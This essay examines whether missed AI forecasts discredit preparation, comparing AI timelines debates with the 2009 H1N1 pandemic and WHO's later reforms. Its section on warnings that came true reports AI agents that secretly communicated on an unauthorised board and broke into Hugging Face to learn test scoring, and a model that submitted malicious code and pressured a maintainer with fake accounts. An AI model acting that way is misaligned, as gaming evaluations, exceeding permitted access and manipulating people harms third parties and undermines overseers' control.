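In April 2025, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In it, AI agents take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of its two endings is a disaster for humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before. People took the scenario seriously partly because of an earlier one he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the earlier scenario reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though one of his co-authors writes that blog.

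Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were later. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster is 80% sure that AGI won't arrive that year, and the median is in the middle of 2029.

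The distinction is sound, but the misunderstanding was predictable. A title that names a year will make most people think of that year, and the note appeared more than seven months after publication.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the changed median forecasts for Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five people who wrote AI 2027.

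| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecasters complained that several papers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. Still, Kokotajlo's median had moved back by more than two years in nine months. Over a longer period it had moved closer. In 2018 it was about 2070, and from late 2022 to January 2025 it was 2027.

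Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

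Their main reason for the change was a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% under even the forecasters' most aggressive model. They were right to change their minds, but forecasts that changed this much in three months may well change again.

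Many of the scenario's smaller predictions have also come due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would fix 85% of the bugs in a standard test of programming skill by mid-2025, but the best model fixed 74.5%. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue was too low, as revenue reached about $20 billion.

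In the scenario, full automation of programming and the run-up to superintelligence take up 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take up months 32 to 51, from about December 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move this period to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Most of what they measured has therefore happened later than "AI 2027" predicted, but the date for its main prediction hasn't arrived, and its writers now think that prediction is more likely than they did a year ago.

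### GPT-2 and the elections of 2024

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text in plausible English. It published only a much smaller version because it worried people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers shortened OpenAI's explanation to "too dangerous to release".

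OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two recent graduates had already built and published their own copy in August. People still often cite GPT-2 as an example of a false alarm.

It fits the description badly. OpenAI had named possible misuses without saying when they would happen, and it released the model after watching for misuse and finding little. The nine-month delay did very little harm, and by OpenAI's account it was partly practice for stronger models. But it can't have prevented much harm either, given how easily outsiders copied the model. In April 2026 Fortune applied the same "too dangerous to release" label to a model of Anthropic's. This time there was firmer evidence of danger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security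 Institute, December 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to break through the institute's small test network.

The warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, did concern a specific year, 2024, when more than 50 countries held national elections. In December 2023 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist in Seattle, told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in the American campaign. He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong.

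In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and nobody can count what people share in private messages. Even so, enough deepfakes to change a major election would probably have left more traces.

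Etzioni's forecast was therefore a false alarm in the same sense as the 2009 pandemic. But that is a poor argument against the people who worry about superintelligence, because Etzioni had argued in a 2016 article that most experts did not regard it as a threat.

### Those who expected too little

Lists of failed predictions rarely include forecasts that proved too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that being too cautious was by far the more common mistake.

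| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, length of task AI can do reliably | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
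| "AI 2027", yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers, AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR's task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

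The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin. Todd suggests assuming that whatever they promise in six months will take six to eighteen months.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, expected faster AI progress than most people did and still underestimated it badly. He attributes part of the error to uncertainty in early 2025, when nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. He set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, and the new one continued.

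The surprise was greatest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy". But Schmidt is also on Keenable's list of misses for predicting in 2025 that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which suggests that people can be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about how fast employers will change.

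Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result fits the view he argued in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Epoch AI, a research institute, found more mixed results when it compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. On the bug-fixing test, they expected 88% and the best result was 81%. Forecasters therefore did not always underestimate progress, though underestimation seems to have become much worse in 2026 as progress sped up.

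Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Someone who heard in 2024 that AI would soon transform working life, and then saw the same colleagues doing much the same jobs, could reasonably feel that the warning was exaggerated.

The claim that AI warnings keep failing to come true is correct about some forecasts that gave specific dates, especially Musk's. But nearly everyone who gave warnings was right about the direction of progress, and by December 2026 AI had advanced faster than in most forecasts.

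### Warnings that came true in 2026

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is dangerous. The more relevant evidence is whether systems have begun to misbehave in the ways safety researchers described. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described several ways a capable system might go wrong but didn't say when. One was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

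In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is very close to what the 2016 paper described.

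The same month, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British government test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

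Both incidents happened in hacking tests, where a model has more reason than usual to attack something, and the safeguards were off in the British test. Neither came close to a catastrophe. Like the early human cases of H5N1, they show that the danger is real but not how large it will become.

Counting only the hits is another risk. A conditional warning without a date can come true at any time but never visibly miss, so a list of such warnings will always look better over time. A general statement that AI might one day do harm deserves almost no credit. The 2016 paper deserves more than most because it described a specific mechanism and because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart.

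### The next dates

Several forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027, including Musk's, those of Lifland and colleagues, and one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In late November 2026, Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can.

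If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't prove Legg wrong, because forecasts made with 65% confidence should miss about one time in three. Keenable's list already includes one of his older forecasts, though its compilers acknowledge that he gave it as the most likely year, not as a promise.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and founded it with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). But he sets a much higher standard than Legg, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system given only what scientists knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. So Legg's prediction could come true at the end of 2027 without Hassabis's standard being met, and a newspaper could truthfully report either that AGI had arrived or that it had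 not.

Hassabis's forecast can't be clearly wrong until October 2029. In 2023, Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be clearly wrong until 2043.

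## Could missed AI forecasts discredit preparation in the same way?

Some people think missed forecasts have already discredited preparation for advanced AI. In December 2024, the technology journalist Kevin Roose said at a New York Times conference that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and none had ended the world.

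AI warnings can lose credibility in this way even if nobody has made a false prediction. Someone who heard in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and has since seen dozens of new models come out, may feel that the warning failed each time. But the warning gave no date and was about much more capable systems.

Gary Marcus fears the same result, although he has long argued that AGI is not close. He warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that exaggerated claims may lead to a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

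Most of his essay is about a different harm. He argues that people who insisted AGI was nearly here gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may be partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones operating without human control. Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. If Marcus is right, the warnings did harm because officials accepted that AI would be extremely powerful but ignored the claim that it would be hard to control.

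### The reaction to GPT-5

Officials most clearly used a disappointment to dismiss AI warnings after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but its launch was full of bugs, and OpenAI angered users by suddenly withdrawing its older models. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces MIT Technology Review's interviews with 20 people in AI safety and governance, describes how two White House advisers responded. David Sacks, an investor who was then President Donald Trump's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

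GPT-5 alone could not prove that. Hardly any prominent forecaster had expected AGI by August 2025, and those who thought it likely by the end of 2027 still had more than two years left. GPT-5 was also a large improvement on GPT-4, but the last step looked small because OpenAI had released several models in between. The launch was at most weak evidence that progress had slowed. Most of the people interviewed said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", called the two advisers' statements "deranged and/or dishonest".

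The disappointment did not determine the policy, because Sacks and Krishnan were defending a position the administration had held before GPT-5 came out. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) recounts that Trump rescinded a 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in January 2025. Sacks and Krishnan's argument could still have swayed undecided people, and some of those interviewed worried that it would weaken support for new AI laws in Europe and California.

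Safety advocates also replied more generally that the case for concern, in the words of Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it now. She added that most estimates of the time remaining had fallen from many decades to between a few years and 20. A delay of a year or two is small compared with that change.

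The reply is logically sound, but it works best for people who never relied on a date. Some advocates attracted attention by naming years, and they can't say that dates never mattered once those years have passed.

### Have people always feared new technology?

A broader accusation is that people predict doom from every new technology. At the same conference, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. If so, the public would have good reason to ignore the latest warning.

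There is no sign that credible experts expected railways or power lines to wipe out humanity. People feared accidents and injuries, sometimes foolishly and sometimes sensibly. Some Victorian doctors feared that the jolting and speed of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws required insane people to travel in separate carriages. In 1889 a crowd in New York saw the body of John Feeks, a telegraph lineman killed by electricity, burning among the overhead wires, and many New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables.

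The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match but still a poor comparison. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, explained why this would not happen, and physicists overwhelmingly agreed. In AI, some of the field's most honoured scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are giving the warning themselves. That doesn't make the warning true, since many influenza experts were also alarmed in the spring of 2009.

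The Y2K bug is more instructive. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers worked on repairs for more than a decade, governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent an accidental missile launch. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people now remember it as a panic. The repairs were part of the reason so little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

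The Y2K case shows that a warning can look false because people acted on it. The same could happen with AI, but it would be harder to prove. Programmers knew how to repair a two-digit date and could show what would have failed without the repair. There is no agreed method for making a superintelligent system safe, so if one proved harmless, people would argue about whether the precautions had made any difference.

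Movements that have repeated a warning for decades would be a better comparison than single scares. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the middle of the last century, and many people still take them seriously although no such war has happened. Many people also still take climate activists seriously, even though some of their worst predictions have not come true. But critics of environmentalism still bring up Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Unlike most anti-nuclear campaigners, Ehrlich named a decade, which fits the idea that warnings lose credibility when they give a date and it passes. A few examples from memory can't establish this, because people tend to forget the movements that lost all credibility. A systematic history would have to include those too.

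### The two cases compared

The backlash after 2009 had several ingredients, and AI has only some of them.

| | 2009 pandemic | Advanced AI up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A memorable date or number | 65,000 possible British deaths | 2027 for AGI, among many other dates |
| Visible spending on precautions | Tens of millions of unused vaccine doses | Very little by governments |
| Someone who seems to profit from the alarm | Makers of vaccines and antivirals | AI companies |
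| Official inquiries | Into whether WHO had exaggerated | Into harm that an AI system did |
| Later caution | Plausible at WHO in 2014 and in French stockpiling | Two White House advisers dismissed warnings in 2025 |

Numbers in proposed rules can cause as much trouble as dates. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations, because it said a badly misdirected one might threaten human existence. Companies had already released models trained with that much computation, and no catastrophe followed. Like the British figure of 65,000 deaths, the threshold is easy to quote later as a failed forecast, even though it was not a forecast.

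The suspicion about profit is in one respect stronger than it was with vaccine makers, because AI companies are themselves among the loudest sources of the warnings. It is also stranger, because they sell the product they say is dangerous, while vaccine makers sold the remedy. Critics disagree about how the companies would profit from the warnings. Marcus thinks they work as advertising. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, accused the companies of "rent-seeking", meaning that they want rules that will keep out competitors, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Ted Budd, another Republican senator, wondered whether they were creating demand for their own future security products. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want to slow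 down because they were spending money so fast.

Some of this may be true. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small one. But a financial motive does little to explain why researchers leave these companies to give the same warnings, or why university scientists with nothing to sell give them too. WHO's review panel found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the 2009 declaration, although critics had thought the motive obvious. A motive is a reason to check a warning against other evidence, and there is now a good deal of other evidence about AI.

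The clearest difference from H1N1 is that the public has spent little because of AI forecasts. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, but ABC News reports that little followed. Taxpayers haven't bought anything comparable to the H1N1 vaccine that expired in warehouses, so a missed AI forecast mostly embarrasses the forecaster.

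That would change if governments imposed costly restrictions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and halt other advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such controls, published an opinion piece by Marc Hyden, *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, in which he predicted that the bill would deprive the country of new medicines, economic growth and its lead over China. If Congress passed the bill and no catastrophe occurred anywhere, critics could blame it for those losses. The losses would be harder to measure than surplus vaccine, but they could be far larger.

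An official inquiry could also turn against the people who gave the warnings, as it did in Strasbourg, where Flynn asked whether there had been too much caution. So far, at least one AI inquiry is about too little caution. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began investigating OpenAI in September because its system had hacked into another AI company.

AI also differs from an influenza outbreak in ways that affect how people can judge a warning. An outbreak ends, and within a few years epidemiologists can estimate how many people it killed. When a forecast date for AGI passes without it, the danger remains, and AGI may be closer than before. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2028. If 2027 ends without AGI, the chance for 2028 rises to 15 / 70, or about 21%. A listener should also trust the forecaster a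 little less after the miss, which works against that increase, but the miss is no reason to assume that the danger has passed.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) draws a related distinction between the direction of a forecast and its speed and scale. People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate its own development, that this will quickly lead to systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world within years. Each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and a missed date counts mainly against the speed. Rejecting these beliefs entirely because AGI did not arrive in 2025 is the same mistake as concluding from 2009 that pandemics are harmless.

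AI has no equivalent of WHO either. Margaret Chan declared the pandemic and later declared it over, and parliamentarians knew whom to question. Warnings about AI come from scientists, executives, former employees and Elon Musk, and none of them can speak for the rest. This should limit the damage from any one failure, since Musk's missed dates are no reason to doubt Bengio. But it also means nobody can retract a bad forecast on behalf of the others, and critics can attribute the worst one to everyone.

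### Warnings and opinion in 2026

A new round of warnings in September 2026 gave some indication of whether people had stopped listening. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic in protest, said that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. A colleague put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Musk also asked for more government oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their models had broken into outside organisations.

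Politicians paid attention to the warnings about AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) described AI's dangers as an urgent issue in the midterm elections.

The public was worried too. In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share who thought it too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

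These results are hard to reconcile with widespread indifference, but they don't rule out alarm fatigue. The poll came within weeks of frightening news, and a single survey can't show whether people would have worried more without the earlier missed dates. Its published results also don't cover trust in forecasters. People can want slower development for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction or forecasts of AGI, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the reporters but said his main fear was losing his job to self-driving lorries.

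Respondents trusted the politicians who would have to act much less. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could do a good job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If preparation fails, distrust of politicians may be a larger cause than distrust of forecasters.

### Why some politicians refused to act

Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX" and said that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. His accusation is similar to Wodarg's charge that the 2009 pandemic was fake, which Wodarg made after most people had seen how mild the pandemic was. When Trump spoke, nobody knew how dangerous AI would become, so people evidently can call a warning a fraud before it has turned out to be a false alarm.

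Other Republicans gave reasons that had little to do with missed dates. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing, a congressman and former software entrepreneur, who saw "a false sense of urgency". He thought executives who feared their own technology could stop building it, so there must be "something else going on". Ralph Norman, another congressman, thought the subject was too complex for Congress to act on quickly. Budd objected that China would not slow down.

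Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks made a similar argument to Downing's, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. One good reason is that a company that slows alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, who may then build the dangerous system anyway. A rule that binds all of them removes that problem. This explains why sincere executives would ask for regulation, though it doesn't prove that these executives are sincere. In 2025 Sacks had said that the warnings were wrong, but a year later he was questioning why companies wanted the government involved. By then, rapid progress had made it much harder to argue that AI was falling short of expectations.

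Hyden's article comes closest to the complaint about crying wolf. It opens with people who expected the world to end in 2012 because of the Mayan calendar, then mentions a climate prediction by Greta Thunberg. But his examples of failed prophecy come from outside AI, and he mainly argues that companies can regulate themselves. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, refers to COVID-19 rather than H1N1. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so it was no false alarm, but many still resent the measures governments took against it, and that resentment can apparently carry over to AI. Lind's case against new regulation doesn't depend on this resentment, however. He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that existing laws in each field, with some changes, can deal with the dangers.

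Politicians' public reasons may not be their real ones. Some may have a failed forecast in mind without mentioning it, or may use whichever argument suits a position they already hold, as Sacks and Krishnan did in 2025. Still, suspicion of the companies was much more prominent in the September debate than missed forecasts.

Not all Republicans were dismissive. Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House task force on AI, said that "the sooner we can act, the better" and referred to recent "warning shots". Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed standards that would let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks, monitor it and cut it off. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Sanders bill would also create a new federal department for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that members of Congress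 had put forward three other major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in November for a global framework for managing AI risks.

Introducing a bill or making a speech takes little effort, so none of this proves that governments will prepare. But if Congress passes nothing, alarm fatigue won't be the obvious explanation. A bipartisan bill to protect children online has repeatedly stalled without anyone claiming that its supporters had raised false alarms. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget.

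The evidence that missed forecasts have discredited preparation is therefore limited so far. They gave two White House advisers a useful argument in 2025, but by the following autumn faster progress and actual break-ins had revived the concern. This fits the Bayesian example, in which one real alarm restores more trust than a false one removes. Trust restored this way is fragile, because it depends on AI continuing to advance or misbehave where people can see it. Coxon's date and several AGI forecasts all fall around the end of 2027, and after a quiet year before then, people could make the same argument again.

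### The evidence dilemma

Even a government that believes the warnings has to decide how much evidence to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired and about 30 countries supported, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI can gain new abilities quickly, before researchers understand the risks. Measures based on early, limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it.

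The rule for buying vaccine can be extended to cover this choice. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss it would prevent. Suppose that waiting will reveal whether the danger is real, but that there is a chance *q* that the proof comes too late to avoid the loss. Acting now costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is unreal. If it is real, the government pays *C* later and also suffers the loss with probability *q*. Acting now is better if

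*C* < *p* × (*C* + *q* × *L*), or equivalently *p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If there is a 10% chance that a danger is real and a 20% chance that proof of it would come too late, a precaution is worth taking now when the loss it would prevent is more than 45 times its cost. If the chance that proof comes too late is 50%, the loss need only be more than 18 times the cost. If proof always came in time, waiting would be better however large the loss.

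People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about *q*. Lind and Hyden trust existing laws and companies to respond as problems appear, which makes sense if the problems start small. Those who fear superintelligence think the first unmistakable proof of danger could be a system that nobody can stop. The break-ins of 2026 lend some support to both views, because they gave lawmakers a warning before any catastrophe, but only after companies had built agents capable of such break-ins.

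The size of *C* matters as much. Requiring outside tests or reports of serious incidents costs much less than halting development, so it takes much less evidence to justify. But like a cautious hospital alarm, a correct decision to act early will usually look unnecessary afterwards, and the more a government spent, the more its critics will sound like those who criticized the H1N1 response in 2010.

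## How can a warning be given so that a mild outcome does not discredit the next one?

In 2009 WHO's only term for the H1N1 outbreak was "pandemic", and when the outbreak proved mild, WHO had no good way to qualify or withdraw it. Nobody can guarantee that an early warning will be right, but officials can decide in advance how to describe severity, what a declaration triggers and how to stand down, so that their credibility depends less on the outcome. Health authorities changed several of these practices after 2009, and people who warn about AI could adopt some of the changes.

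### Rating severity separately

The panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO recommended measuring the severity of every influenza epidemic, including ordinary winter ones, so that countries could practise before the next pandemic. It also wanted WHO to define "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in numbers and to state how uncertain each estimate was. WHO launched its method, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA), in March 2017, about six years after the panel reported.

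According to WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA*, countries that use PISA rate how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, how much illness and death it causes, and how much it strains health care. They compare data they already collect with data from earlier years. The second edition of WHO's guide, *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)*, bases the thresholds between categories on those past records. A country with ten winters of hospital figures might, for instance, call the strain on hospitals high only if it exceeded the peaks of nine of those winters.

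With separate ratings for spread, strain on hospitals and deaths, a European government in late 2009 could have reported that the virus was spreading fast and that hospitals were coping. Nobody would have had to call the whole event "mild" or "moderate". A rating for deaths could still have hidden how young the victims were, unless the country also rated each age group separately.

PISA is least reliable in the first weeks of a pandemic, when officials most need it. WHO expects countries to use special investigations and modelling as well. Because PISA compares a pandemic with recent years, its top category might also cover both a repeat of 1957 and a repeat of 1918. But a scale based on past pandemics would be even worse. Sandman and Lanard point out in *The “Fake Pandemic” Charge Goes Mainstream and WHO’s Credibility Nosedives* that two of the three twentieth-century pandemics look very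 mild beside 1918, which leaves almost nothing in the middle. PISA has not been tested in an influenza pandemic, because none has occurred since 2009.

### Fewer phases and a way to stand down

WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* replaced the 2009 guidance in May 2013 and replaced its six phases with four: an interpandemic phase, an alert phase once a new influenza subtype has infected people, a pandemic phase, and a transition phase as the danger recedes.

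More importantly, WHO stopped linking each country's actions to the global phase. Governments had prepared for a severe pandemic and in 2009 "appeared unable to adapt" to a more moderate one, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017). WHO now tells each government to act on its own assessment of the risk. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing (WHO, 2013).

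The separation is incomplete because the Director-General can still declare a pandemic, and WHO acknowledged that a declaration may bring contracts into effect. Governments and companies write those contracts, so WHO can't stop them from using its declaration as a trigger. WHO can only make the declaration reflect the danger more accurately, by basing it on an assessment of risk instead of a count of affected regions.

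The transition phase should make it easier for officials to lower an alert. Sandman and Lanard think WHO warned the world fairly well in 2009 but then failed at lowering the alert. They compare the pandemic to a hurricane that briefly looked like a Category 4, turned out to be barely a Category 1 and then dissipated. Forecasters can lower a hurricane's category without seeming to admit that they invented the storm. An update on Sandman's website in January 2010 described the pandemic as real and mild so far, but probably not over. WHO could have said the same without retracting it later, whatever the virus did. But WHO already had a "post-peak" period in June 2010 and chose not to use it, so a new phase doesn't guarantee that officials will lower an alert while critics are attacking them.

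### Names and corrections

The review panel wanted WHO to disclose the names and relevant relationships of Emergency Committee members when it proposed to appoint them, and to invite public comment during a probationary period. WHO has since published members' names while their committees were still meeting, including the MERS and COVID-19 committees. The discussions remain private so that advisers can speak frankly. The panel accepted this but thought it made openness about the advisers more important. Publishing names stops people from suspecting that WHO is hiding its advisers, although it doesn't remove conflicts of interest and can expose advisers to lobbying or abuse.

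WHO has also become more open about corrections. In 2009 it changed its description of a pandemic without announcing it. Its Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026 originally mentioned a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a further test was negative. WHO corrected the statement the same day and added a note giving both the old wording and the new.

### Contracts with a way out

The panel's advice on vaccine contracts was mostly about getting vaccine to poorer countries. The panel proposed that manufacturers give 10% of each production run to a global pool, and that advance agreements last three to five years and cover any influenza subtype. It left exit terms to the governments that buy the vaccine.

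A rough calculation shows how much an exit can be worth. France's original order of 94 million doses would have cost about €680 million at the average price it paid. Suppose that the chance of a severe pandemic is 10%, and that a break clause lets the government cancel half of the doses for 16% of their price, the rate France negotiated in 2010. If the pandemic is mild, the government spends about €394 million. If it is severe, the government takes every dose and spends €680 million. The average cost is

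0.9 × 394 + 0.1 × 680 ≈ €423 million.

The clause therefore saves a government about €257 million on average, though less if it could have renegotiated anyway, as France did. The manufacturer loses that money, so it will want a higher price per dose or refuse the clause, as GSK did with the British government.

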